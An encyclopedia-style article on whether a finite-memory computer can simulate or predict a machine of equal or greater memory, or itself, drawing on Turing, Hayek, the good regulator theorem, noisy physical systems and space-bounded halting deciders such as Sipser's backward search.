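# Whether a finite computer can predict a computer of equal or greater memory, and whether it can simulate itself

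## What it means to simulate, model or predict a machine

Computer simulation uses one machine to work out the behaviour of another machine or of a physical system. A virtual machine, for example, is a program that behaves like a second computer inside the first. *Can a computer (or human) simulate itself?* (2016), a blog post, notes that the simulated computer normally has less memory than the one it runs on, then asks whether a computer could also simulate a machine with capabilities equal to its own. Harder versions of this question are whether a computer with a fixed amount of memory can simulate, or at least predict, a computer with more memory, and whether it can simulate or predict itself.

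One question is whether a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can compute what an identical laptop running some program will do. Another is whether it can compute what it will do itself. Here, the target is the machine being simulated or predicted, and the predictor is the machine doing the simulating or predicting. In self-prediction, one laptop is both.

A quick argument for "no" is that a complete copy of the target's memory takes up all 16 gigabytes and leaves no room for the simulating program. A quick argument for "yes" is that the second laptop may be running a program that counts to a million and stops, in which case a few bytes are enough to predict the result. Each argument holds for a different task, and much of the disagreement on this subject comes from people having different tasks in mind.

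### States, rules, inputs and outputs

A computer's memory consists of bits, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. The state of the machine (or its configuration) is everything in its memory at one moment, including the record of which instruction comes next. Three bits allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and n bits allow 2^n. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, ran this sum in the other direction and measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of its states. The computer then working at Manchester came out at about 165,000. Sixteen gigabytes come to roughly 137 billion bits, some 830,000 times as much, and the number of possible states is a number with about 41 billion digits. (The laptop's disk and the small stores inside its processor would make it larger still.)

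A finite machine is a computer with a fixed amount of memory. It is deterministic if its current state and any input allow only one next state, which is given by its update rule. Turing's example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second. An operator can stop the wheel with a lever, and a lamp lights up in one of the three positions. The wheel's position is the state, the lever is the input, and the lamp is the output, which is the only part an outsider sees.

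Turing observed that it seems always possible to predict every future state of a machine that jumps between clearly separate states, given its starting state and inputs. He compared this with Laplace's idea that a complete description of the universe at one moment would be enough to predict its whole future, and thought his own version much nearer to being practicable. In the physical universe, a tiny error about one electron may grow until it changes the prediction of whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow this way in the machines Turing described. Predicting a laptop is difficult because of memory, time, and how the predictor and the target are connected, not because of imprecise measurement, the usual reason weather forecasts fail.

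### A machine with three bits

One example small enough to write out in full is a machine with three bits of memory, which hold a number from 0 to 7. At each step, if the number is even, the machine halves it; if odd, it multiplies the number by three, adds one, and keeps only the last three binary digits. Fixed wiring carries out the rule, so the three bits are the whole state. The machine has halted when a step leaves its state unchanged.

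| State | As a number | Next state | What happens from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 000 | has halted |
| 001 | 1 | 100 | goes round the loop 1, 4, 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 001 | goes round the loop 2, 1, 4 |
| 011 | 3 | 010 | enters the loop after one step |
| 100 | 4 | 010 | goes round the loop 4, 2, 1 |
| 101 | 5 | 000 | halts after one step |
| 110 | 6 | 011 | enters the loop after two steps |
| 111 | 7 | 110 | enters the loop after three steps |

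If the machine starts at 7, it passes through 6 and 3, then cycles through 2, 1 and 4 forever. If it starts at 5, it goes to 0 and stays there.

A different rule would give a different table, but any three-bit machine eventually halts or loops. Such a machine has only eight possible states. If it runs for eight steps, the list of its states has nine entries, the starting state and its eight successors, so at least one state appears twice. The rule always gives the same successor to the same state, so whatever followed the first appearance also follows the second, and the machine repeats the same cycle of states. If the cycle contains only one state, the machine has halted. By the same reasoning, a machine with n bits must repeat a state within 2^n steps. This assumes that the machine receives no new input, so a laptop on which somebody is typing need not repeat itself.

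The table also shows two ways to answer a question about the machine, such as whether it will halt from 7. One is to follow it through 6, 3, 2, 1, 4 and back to 2, and notice the repetition. This is full simulation, which means following the target through every one of its states, in order. The other is to remember that the machine halts only from 0 and 5, and check whether 7 is on that list. Both ways yield a prediction (or forecast), a correct statement of some chosen fact about the target's behaviour, such as an output or whether it halts. A prediction can rest on a full simulation but does not have to. However, somebody has to find the list first, and writing out the table to find it is not feasible for a machine with 137 billion bits.

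### Turing machines and real computers

Most of the theory on this subject concerns a different kind of machine, the Turing machine, which Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). It has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. A finite table of instructions determines, from the present condition and the scanned symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Textbooks usually call the internal conditions "states", which can be confusing because they don't include the tape. A laptop's state corresponds to what Turing called the complete configuration, which consists of the internal condition, the contents of the tape, and the position of the scanned square.

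The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes two idealisations in the definition, an infinite tape and unlimited time for a computation. They ensure that no function counts as uncomputable merely because memory or time ran out. As a result, some functions a Turing machine can compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

A real computer has neither an infinite tape nor unlimited time. Turing remarked in 1950 that most actual computers have only a finite store, though one can imagine adding more as required. Similarly, David Wolpert's *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) uses a laptop as a stand-in for a Turing machine, with memory that one can extend by any finite amount, as many times as necessary. Princeton University's course page *Universality* states that Java matches the power of a Turing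 machine only if its memory is assumed to be unbounded. Without that assumption, the Turing machine is strictly more powerful.

Without that assumption, the laptop is, in principle, an enormous version of the three-bit machine. O'Reilly's textbook *Computer Science* describes it as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a table of transitions between them, and puts the number of states for a single gigabyte at more than 2^1,000,000,000. The best-known impossibility result in the field, the unsolvability of the halting problem, does not apply to the 16-gigabyte laptop, because that result concerns targets whose memory can grow without limit.

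### Universal machines, program text and running state

Turing's 1936 paper also contains the idea that lets one computer imitate another. A universal machine is a single Turing machine that can do the work of any other, given a description of that machine on its tape. One region of the tape holds the target machine's table of instructions, coded as a string of letters, and another holds the target's successive complete configurations. To produce the next configuration, the universal machine reads the target's current condition and scanned symbol from the latest one, finds the matching instruction in the table, and copies out the configuration with the changes specified by that instruction. It repeats these steps for each new configuration.

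That is full simulation in the strict sense. Turing's version leaves all the old configurations on the tape, so the record keeps growing even if the target repeats a short cycle of configurations. A simulator could instead erase the old configurations, because each one depends only on the one before it. It would still need memory for the target's instructions, the current configuration and its own intermediate work. A simulator's overhead is the memory or time it needs beyond what the target uses.

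The two regions of the tape correspond to a program's text and its running state. The text is the fixed list of instructions, and the running state is everything in memory at a given moment while the machine carries them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the text describes a machine by "what it should do" and the running state by "what it is doing". Turing's first example was a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. Its entire table of instructions can be written as a 47-digit number, while the contents of its tape grow without end.

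On a laptop, a program's text stays on the disk until the operating system loads it into memory. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2008), a chapter of a textbook on operating systems, explains that the loaded program consists of its code and initial data, plus a stack and a heap, regions that hold its working data. A program with a few kilobytes of text can fill all 16 gigabytes of the laptop's memory. Storing a target's program therefore takes little memory, but storing its running state may take a lot. The same distinction applies to a machine that examines itself. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2006) pointed out on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics that a program can inspect its own text and might find a division by zero or a simple infinite loop there. No theorem of Turing's or Gödel's forbids that. A full copy of the program's own running state would be much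 larger than its text.

### Five tasks behind one question

With these terms in place, "can the first laptop compute what the second will do?" comes apart into at least five questions.

- Can it carry out a full simulation? The first laptop would have to reproduce every state of the second, in order. Wolpert works with a slightly weaker requirement. His simulating computer must arrive at the target's complete state at one chosen future moment and then stop; he calls it trajectory simulation if the computer has to deliver a whole series of such moments. His definition allows the operators to set up the computer differently for each moment, and it puts no limit on how long the calculation takes. On either version the answer includes at least one whole state of the target, all 16 gigabytes of it.

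- Can it predict a single output? Here the answer may be as short as one bit: whether the program halts, or whether the last digit it prints is even. How much working memory the predictor needs on the way to a one-bit answer is another matter, and the shortness of the answer does not settle it.

- Can it predict before the event? A correct forecast that arrives after the target has acted is no use to anybody who needed a warning. Turing claimed in 1950 that a digital computer could mimic any machine with separate states, and he attached conditions to the claim: the computer needs adequate storage, it must work fast enough, and somebody must program it afresh for each new target.

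- Can it predict a target that reads the forecast? Suppose that the second laptop receives the prediction of whether it will print 0 or 1, and that its program is to print the other digit. Whatever the first laptop announces will be wrong, although it could have written the correct answer in a sealed envelope. Self-prediction is exposed to this trouble from the start, since a laptop's forecast about itself sits in its own memory, where the rest of its program can get at it.

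- Can it predict a machine whose program is unknown? Now the predictor sees only inputs and outputs. Turing's wheel already shows the problem: the lamp is dark in two of the three positions, so a dark lamp does not reveal which of them the wheel is in. He also noted that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that takes its "random" choices from the digits of a number such as π would look much the same.

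Following a machine step by step is easily confused with predicting what it will do ahead of time. In *Re: Finite state machinery* (2000), a mailing-list exchange from December 2000, Rogers and a correspondent argued about whether a finite machine is predictable. Rogers maintained that he could always say fairly precisely what such a machine would do next, even if he did not know how it would end. His correspondent called this a logical absurdity and gave the example of a machine that checks one even number after another to see whether each is the sum of two primes. The only way to tell its next step, the correspondent argued, is to do the same check, and on similar hardware the machine will have finished before the forecast is ready. Both were right, since one can follow the machine but gains no head start by doing so, and their disagreement was really about what counts as predicting it.

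A computer simulates itself, in the sense that matters here, when it runs a simulation of that same computer as part of its own computation. Any computer could also be said to simulate itself perfectly just by running, since it does exactly what it does. *Can a computer (or human) simulate itself?* rules this out as trivial, along with copying the exact state of one computer into an identical twin and starting two identical computers with the same input. A twin started an hour early with the same inputs would show what the other computer was going to do, but neither twin contains a model of anything. Wolpert likewise distinguishes self-simulation from making a clone that runs independently once it exists.

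### Four views

Theorists and programmers have given four main answers to the question of what a finite machine can do here.

- A model must be at least as large as its target, so that no finite machine can hold a full model of a larger machine, of an equal one, or of itself.

- Self-reference blocks self-prediction, because a machine that can consult a forecast of its own behaviour can also do the opposite.

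- Self-simulation is possible, because a program can obtain its own text and run it.

- Less memory than the target's can be enough, if the predictor spends extra time working out again what it has no room to store.

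## The view that a model cannot be smaller than what it models

The proof behind this view compares the number of states each machine can be in. Suppose the target has m bits of memory and the predictor has n, giving them 2^m and 2^n possible states. The predictor tracks the target if an observer who sees only the predictor's memory can always determine the target's current state, using a fixed code that assigns one target state to each predictor state. If n is less than m, there are fewer predictor states than target states, so at least two target states must share a predictor state. The observer reads the same result in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A predictor that tracks every state without error therefore needs at least m bits of memory.

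Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle, by which ten letters cannot go into nine pigeonholes without at least two sharing a hole. The proof holds whatever the predictor's speed or program. *Can a computer (or human) simulate itself?* raises the possibility of storing the target's state in compressed form and unpacking it on demand. This works for some states but cannot work for all of them, because there are 2^m strings of m bits and only 2^m − 1 shorter ones. Any compression scheme shortens fewer than one state in 500 by ten bits or more.

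The count includes only states that the target can be in. The three-bit machine that halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 has eight states, but after three steps from any starting state it is always at 0, 1, 2 or 4, so two bits are then enough to track it. The proof also assumes that the predictor keeps everything it needs in its own memory from one step to the next. The proof does not apply to a predictor that can reread a record of the target's starting state and recompute what it has not stored.

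A machine has just enough states to represent another machine of equal size. If both have n bits, representing each target state with a different predictor state uses all 2^n predictor states. Reserving even one bit for another purpose, such as recording whether the simulation is running or paused, leaves only half the states needed. A 16-gigabyte laptop that reserves one of its 137 billion bits can therefore represent only half the states of an identical laptop. If it reserves none, it is the same machine as its twin with the states relabelled.

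Simulating every n-bit machine is harder still, because the predictor must also store the target's update rule unless it is supplied from outside. In a three-bit machine, each of the eight states can have any of eight successors, so there are 8^8 = 16,777,216 possible rules. Specifying one takes 24 bits, on top of the three bits for the state. For an n-bit machine, the rule takes n × 2^n bits. Twin laptops don't need this extra memory because their shared processor design gives them the same rule, and the programs they run are part of their state.

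### Emulators, virtual machines and disks

An emulator is much like a virtual machine, except that the computer it imitates usually has a different design from the one it runs on. Both have to store the contents of the target's memory and processor registers (the small stores that hold the numbers in use). They also need their own code, working space, and tables that record where they have put each part of the target's memory. The code is the same size whether the target has one gigabyte or a hundred, so the overhead can be a small fraction of the total, but it is never zero. *Can a computer (or human) simulate itself?* states that, in practice, a computer can simulate its equal if it gets a little extra memory for the simulation program.

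Without the extra memory, the simulated machine has to be smaller. If the overhead were one gigabyte, the 16-gigabyte laptop could simulate a machine with 15, which could simulate one with 14, and no memory would be left after sixteen layers.

A virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory can often run well on a 16-gigabyte laptop, which seems to be an exception. The laptop allocates memory only as the virtual machine fills it, and most programs never fill it. If the virtual machine's memory does fill up, the laptop starts swapping: it moves blocks of memory to its disk and brings them back when the program needs them. The disk also holds bits, so the laptop is now using more memory than its 16 gigabytes. A fair count includes the disk on both sides, and the simulated laptop may have a full disk of its own. The blog post rules out uncounted storage by letting the simulating computer read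 the target's state from an outside device only if somebody removes the device before the simulation starts.

### Hayek's argument about the brain

Matt Gingell (1999) also defended the view, in terms of atoms rather than bits, in *Re: Tough questions*, a post to the Extropians mailing list (a forum for futurists). Gingell argued that a system of N atoms cannot simulate a system of N + 1 atoms "in real time with perfect fidelity". If it could, it could also simulate itself and have one atom's worth of computing power left over. The simulated copy could do the same, and so on without end, which would provide infinite computing power. Gingell concluded that a computer simulating our universe in real time, in a world with our physics, must be at least as big as the universe.

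Gingell's two conditions, perfect fidelity and real time, both matter. Without perfect fidelity, the simulator could leave out atoms that don't affect the result. Gingell included the real-time condition because he was counting work done per second as well as storage. The pigeonhole proof doesn't need that condition for storage alone, since a slow simulator needs as many states as a fast one.

The economist Friedrich Hayek had worked out a more elaborate version almost half a century earlier, in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He treated explanation as a kind of sorting, in which the brain assigns events to classes and combines the classes into models. He claimed that any apparatus that classifies must have a more complex structure than the objects it classifies. If so, nothing can fully explain objects as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

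To turn this into a proof, Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of classes to which it can respond differently. An object with ten yes-or-no properties belongs to at most ten classes, but an apparatus that responds differently to every combination of them has to distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of object. His simplest illustration was a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, while the machine needs a different response for each of many lengths. He argued that an apparatus that builds models must be even more complex, because it has to represent how each element would behave in many situations other than the present one.

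Hayek also gave the example of a calculating machine whose highest possible result is 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to reach that result by adding two different numbers, 499,999,999 ways to reach 999,999,998, and so on down. He concluded that no calculating machine can work out how many different operations it can perform, because the answer is far larger than any number it can show.

The proof is flawed because it measures the object by the length of its list of properties but the apparatus by the number of possible lists. A list of ten yes-or-no properties takes ten bits to write down, and an apparatus with 1,024 states has ten bits of memory, so the two are equal when measured in the same units. Hayek's claim then reduces to the pigeonhole result that the apparatus cannot be smaller than the object. It has to be larger only if it also needs room for something besides the description,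 as an emulator does. The calculator example has a similar flaw. The machine can perform 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different numbers. That figure is too long for a nine-digit display, but the machine could show it in two halves and calculate it with a short formula, without listing all the additions.

Hayek's conclusion was also narrower than "the brain cannot be predicted". He distinguished a detailed explanation from what he called an explanation of the principle. Someone who understands clockwork in general knows how a mechanism can turn a pair of hands at constant speed, but cannot say where a particular clock's hands will be at a given moment. Hayek thought people could have this general kind of knowledge about their own brains. He allowed that a more complex brain might explain ours in detail, though not itself, and even that people who knew the principle might build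 a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. As with the disk, the person and the machine together have more memory than the person alone. Paul Lewis (2017), who has studied Hayek's case against reducing mind to physics, describes his main argument as computational, and it does depend on the counting.

### States that no input can tell apart

Most forecasts don't require tracking every state. For example, a ten-bit counter might add one at each pulse, return to 0 after 1,023, and light a lamp when the count is even. A predictor would need ten bits to track all 1,024 states, but only one bit to predict the lamp. It sets the bit to "even" or "odd" to match the starting count, then flips it at each pulse. The prediction is always right, including when the counter returns to 0, because 1,023 is odd and 0 is even.

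Two states are equivalent if every possible sequence of future inputs produces the same outputs from both. Counts of 6 and 800 are equivalent because the lamp will respond to any series of pulses in the same way from either count, but counts of 6 and 7 are not equivalent.

Minimisation replaces a machine with the smallest one that has the same outward behaviour. One standard method starts by grouping states that have the same present output. If some input sends two members of a group to different groups, the method splits that group. It repeats this until no group needs splitting, and each group then becomes one state of the new machine. For the counter, the method starts with a group of 512 even states and a group of 512 odd states. A pulse sends every even state to the odd group and every odd state to the even group, so neither group needs splitting and the new machine has two states.

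The three-bit machine takes one more round. Suppose its only output is a lamp that lights when it has halted at 0. The first grouping has state 0 on its own and the other seven states together. State 5 then splits off because it is the only one of the seven that moves to 0 at the next step. None of the remaining six ever reaches 5 or 0, so the splitting ends. The eight states have become three groups (halted, about to halt, and never going to halt), which fit into two bits.

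The Myhill–Nerode theorem establishes that no method can do better. It puts two histories of inputs in the same class if the target behaves the same after both, whatever inputs follow. The smallest machine with the required behaviour has exactly one state for each class. By the same pigeonhole argument as before, a predictor with fewer states than there are classes must be in the same state after two histories from different classes. Some further inputs make the target behave differently after one history than after the other, so the predictor gets at least one of them wrong. The counting view is therefore right about a predictor that reads each input once and must always have the next output ready, provided that one counts only differences that can show up in the target's behaviour.

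How much memory this saves depends on the target. If the ten-bit counter had a second lamp that lit only at 0, no two of its states would be equivalent, because enough pulses would bring one of them to 0 while the other was at a different number. Its predictor would then need all ten bits. A predictor for a memory chip that returns any stored bit on request needs as much memory as the chip. The same is true, for practical purposes, of a laptop whose user can run a program that prints any part of its memory. A laptop that runs one known program and lets the user press only two keys may need a far smaller predictor.

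Someone also has to find the smaller machine. The grouping method needs a full list of the target's states, and a laptop has too many to list. A programmer who understands the target may see a shortcut, as anyone can with the counter. A small predictor may exist even if a machine of its size could not have discovered it.

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known claim in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, is that a controller must contain a model of what it controls. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) set out to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and suggested that the result applied to the brain as a regulator for its owner's survival. The result does not require a controller to contain a full copy of what it controls, a requirement that would greatly strengthen the counting view.

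Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map on which only the connections are accurate, and found no natural point at which things stopped being models. One definition they considered, from Hartmanis and Stearns, requires three mappings from one machine to another, for states, inputs and outputs. Taking a step and then applying the mappings must give the same result as applying the mappings and then taking the step. Under this definition a model can be far smaller than its original. The one-bit predictor is a model of the ten-bit counter, with the even counts all mapped to one state and the odd counts to the other.

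The theorem itself uses a looser relation. It concerns a system whose condition varies at random, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. For example, a thermostat responds to the weather outside, and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same condition of the system.

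The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator, faced with one condition, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 3. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with three equally likely conditions. The regulator secures outcome 1 in two of them and tosses a coin between outcomes 1 and 3 in the third. Outcome 1 then occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to outcome 1, the entropy falls to zero. Two responses that lead to the same outcome are equally good, so an optimal regulator could still choose between them at random. Conant and Ashby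 ruled this out as unnecessary complexity and acknowledged that optimal regulators of that kind are not models.

In the good regulator theorem, a model is a fixed rule from the system's conditions to the regulator's responses, and such a rule can discard nearly all information about the system. A thermostat that only switches the heating on or off sorts all possible weather into two groups. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that in some set-ups the best regulator gives the same response whatever the system does, which nobody would ordinarily call a model.

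John Wentworth (2021) was harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, where he wrote that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. The proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so a device that just passes on whatever it receives would count as a model. A regulator that behaves as though it had reconstructed the system's state and then acted on it also need not have reconstructed anything internally.

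Wentworth then asked when a regulator does have to store a model. In his version, the regulator receives some information early and some late, and the late information determines its task. It stores as little of the early information as it can while still acting optimally. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the least it can store is equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's condition, given the early information. This is close to the reasoning behind minimisation. The regulator can discard a difference in the early information only if it would not matter for any later task, and when the range of tasks is wide enough, every difference that changes those probabilities matters for at least one task.

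Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a replacement that covers every good regulator, including one that cannot fully observe its surroundings. They call a regulator good if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable range forever. An observer can then treat each state of the regulator as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently as new information comes in. But the belief may be trivial. A doorstop, one of their examples, has a single state and so no memory, yet an observer can credit it with the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the acceptable range. The doorstop is a good regulator however complicated its environment is, so success at control sets no minimum size for the controller. Virgo and colleagues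 contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose task requires a state that changes with the evidence.

### The memory of a physical system

The counting so far applies to machines with a definite number of bits, but a physical system may not have a finite number of states to count. For example, the position of a ball in a one-metre groove could in principle take infinitely many decimal places to write down. Mark Braverman, Jonathan Schneider and Cristóbal Rojas (2015) proposed a definition of memory that covers such systems in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*. They defined a system's memory as the largest amount of information that its state at one moment can carry about its state at the next. For a computer with 2^n states, this is at most n bits, which agrees with the ordinary count.

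Noise makes the ball's memory finite. Suppose that at each step a rule moves the ball to a new position, and then a random jolt shifts it by up to about a thousandth of the groove's length. The jolt erases any finer detail, so about a thousand positions remain distinguishable from one step to the next, and identifying one of them takes about ten bits. With jolts of a millionth of the groove's length, it takes about twenty. In general, noise of size ε leaves a memory of about log₂(1/ε) bits, so making the noise a thousand times smaller adds only about ten bits.

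Braverman and colleagues proposed the thesis that this memory limits what a physical system can compute, even if it runs for ever. They also claimed that predicting the long-term behaviour of a system with s bits of memory, to n binary digits of precision, needs working memory no greater than some fixed power of s + log n. The thesis is named after the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical device can.

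The thesis is a postulate, but Braverman and colleagues proved important cases of it. They showed that any amount of this kind of noise makes the long-run statistics computable for systems confined to a bounded region, whereas mathematicians have built noiseless systems whose long-term behaviour no computer can work out. For systems with a fixed number of dimensions, bell-curve noise and a sufficiently smooth rule of motion, they also gave a method that stays within the thesis's memory bound. The method describes the ball's probable position by roughly n/ε numbers, which is about 20,000 for jolts of a thousandth and 20 digits of precision. Its memory use grows only as a power of the logarithm of n/ε, because it never writes out the whole description at once.

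Such a method predicts statistics, meaning how often the ball will be in each part of the groove once it has settled down. Nobody could forecast the ball's exact position at a distant moment, because that depends on jolts that have not happened yet. "A fixed power" is also a loose limit. The same kind of bound applies to a laptop running a program that makes random choices, and if the power were two, predicting the laptop's long-run statistics could take the square of 137 billion bits, or more than two billion terabytes.

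The companion paper, *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015), proves a lower limit as well. Computing the long-run statistics of these systems in general takes memory at least proportional to log(1/ε), which is about what the system itself has. A noisy system can keep about 1/ε positions apart, so someone can set it up to run any computation that fits into roughly log(1/ε) bits and read the answer from where it settles. Forecasting every such answer in much less memory would contradict the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems solvable with a given amount of memory are not solvable with substantially less, however long the computer runs. The pigeonhole principle would not give this limit, because it does not rule out a smaller model that forecasts only a single bit.

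## The halting argument applied to machines with finite memory

Predicting whether a program ever halts takes only a one-bit answer, but no predictor of any size can always get it right for programs with unlimited memory. The proof must be modified to apply to a machine with finite memory, such as a laptop, and the modified version sets a minimum for the predictor's memory.

### The proof for unlimited memory

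A program can take the text of any program as input, including its own, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own file. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program would stop on that input or run for ever. A halting decider would be a program that always stops and always gives the right answer.

Suppose somebody has written a halting decider, H. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D, which works as follows:

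1. D reads the text of some program p.
2. D runs H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input.
3. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.

Each step is ordinary programming, so if H exists, D exists too. Suppose D runs on its own text. At step 2, H has to determine whether D halts on D's text, which is the run in progress. H always stops, so it must output either "halts" or "runs forever". If it outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", D stops. Either output is wrong, so H is not a correct decider. Since the construction works for any H, there is no halting decider.

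This is a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in which each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. The diagonal cells record whether each program halts on its own text. If H were correct, D's row would contain the opposite of every diagonal entry, so it would differ from every row in the table. That is impossible, because D is a program and must have a row. *A Short History of Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Homer, 2002) traces arguments of this kind to the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor.

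Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks often credit with the result, proves that no machine can determine for every machine whether it will ever print a given symbol. That problem is as hard as the halting problem, which the paper does not discuss. Martin Davis seems to have coined the name "halting problem" in the 1950s, and the short proof with D follows an outline by Christopher Strachey.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs. For any one program and input, either a one-line program that prints "halts" or one that prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Methods that work for only some programs can still be useful. Microsoft's T2 prover, for example, could prove automatically that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. How often such a method must fail depends on how one counts programs. If the Turing machine's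 tape has a left-hand end, nearly all machines with many internal states soon fall off it, and a program can easily predict that. Under some other ways of counting, every method fails on at least a fixed share of programs, however large the programs get.

### Why the proof does not carry over directly

A machine with N bits of memory and no new input must halt or repeat a state within 2^N steps. A decider can therefore simulate it for 2^N steps. If the machine has not halted by then, it never will.

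Course notes from MIT prove the same thing for a Turing machine that cannot move its head off its input. A machine with 10 internal states, 20 tape squares and two symbols has 10 × 20 × 2^20, or about 210 million, possible combinations of state, head position and tape contents. If it is still running after that many steps, it is in a loop.

The diagonal argument fails here because D contains H, and so needs at least as much memory as H. If H uses 2N bits to decide halting for N-bit machines, D is not an N-bit machine. H can then give the correct answer for every N-bit machine even if its answer for D is wrong. The argument works for Turing machines because they have no memory limit that could exclude D from the programs H must cover.

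Marvin Minsky made the point about repetition in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), but warned against relying on it. A computer with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Even if it ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, he wrote, the time galaxies take to evolve would be nothing compared with the time it would need to go through such a cycle. He suspected that theorems resting mainly on the finite number of states "may not carry a great deal of significance".

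The difficulty starts well below a million bits. A 100-bit counter that takes a billion steps per second needs about 40 trillion years to return to its starting point, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Nobody can use a decider that has to wait that long. But Minsky's warning is about time, and a computation can run for trillions of years with little memory, as this counter does with 100 bits.

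### Two methods that need twice the memory

The simplest decider for a target with N bits of memory uses N bits to simulate the target and another N to count its steps. *Space Bounded Computations* (Ranjan, Chang and Hartmanis, 1989) describes this kind of counting as the standard way to force a machine to halt. If the target uses all 16 gigabytes of a laptop's memory, the decider needs about 32 gigabytes.

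Another method runs two copies of the target from the same starting state, moving one copy a single step per round and the other two steps. If the fast copy halts, the target halts. If the target enters a loop, the two copies eventually reach the same state, because once both are in the loop the fast copy gains one step per round on the slow one and cannot skip past it. For example, the three-bit machine that halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 can be started at 7. After one round the slow copy is at 6 and the fast one at 3. After two rounds they are at 3 and 1, and after three they are both at 2, so the machine never halts.

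Storing two copies also takes about 2N bits, but this method is often much faster than counting. The copies reach the same state by the time the slow one has gone once round the loop, whereas counting can't rule out halting until the counter reaches 2^N.

Counting can take far more than twice the target's memory if the target reads a long input that it cannot change, because its position in the input is then part of its state. With a million input symbols and five bits of working memory, the target can have 32 million states, and counting that high takes 25 bits. Ranjan and colleagues point out that the counting method fails for this reason when the working memory is smaller than the logarithm of the input's length.

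### Searching backwards from the halting state

In *Halting space-bounded computations* (1980), Michael Sipser found a method that avoids both the counter and the extra copy. It works backwards from the halting state. A programmer can make any target program clear its memory just before halting, so that it has only one halting state. The target then halts from a given starting state if backward steps from the halting state can reach that starting state.

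A state has only one successor, but it may have several predecessors or none. If a machine has just set a bit to 0, for example, the bit may have been either 0 or 1 before. A backward search therefore has to try every possible predecessor of each state it reaches.

The states that lead to the halting state form a tree, with the halting state at the root and each state's predecessors branching off from it. The tree has no loops, because each state in a deterministic machine has at most one successor. A loop that led to the halting state would need a state with two, one on the loop and one off it.

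The search saves memory because the states it explores form a tree. Searching a graph usually requires a record of the states already visited, to avoid repeating them, and a record of the path back. A tree has no cycles, and the searcher can get back from any state by computing the target's next step.

Another three-bit machine deletes its last binary digit at each step and puts a 0 at the front, so 6 (110) becomes 3 (011), then 1 (001), then 0, where it halts. To undo a step, the searcher removes the 0 from the front and adds either a 0 or a 1 at the end, so the predecessors of 2 (010) are 4 (100) and 5 (101). Neither has a predecessor, because both begin with a 1.

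To find out whether this machine halts from 6, the searcher starts at 0 and goes back to 1, 2 and 4. Since 4 is a dead end, the searcher steps forward to 2, deleting a 0. The deleted 0 shows that it has finished with the predecessor ending in 0, so it next tries 5, the one ending in 1. This is also a dead end. Stepping forward to 2 now deletes a 1, so no predecessors of 2 are left to try, and the searcher steps forward again to 1. From there it goes back to 3 and then to 6, so the machine halts from 6. At each point the searcher stores only the current state, the last digit deleted, and whether it is moving forwards or backwards.

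If the searcher returns to the halting state and has no branches left to try, the answer is "never halts". In the earlier three-bit machine, the searcher goes back from 0 to 5, finds that 5 has no predecessors, and steps forward to 0 again. That completes the search, so the machine runs for ever from every state except 0 and 5.

Williams (2000), in *Space-Efficient Reversible Simulations*, gives rules for such a search on any Turing machine. To undo a step, the searcher moves the head back and restores the symbol the machine overwrote. It numbers the possible previous steps in a fixed order and tries them in turn. Each step of a Turing machine changes so little that recording which to try next takes a fixed amount of memory, however large the target is. On a laptop, an instruction that overwrites a 64-bit number could have 2^64 predecessors, but recording which to try next takes only 64 bits,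 a negligible amount beside the laptop's 137 billion bits.

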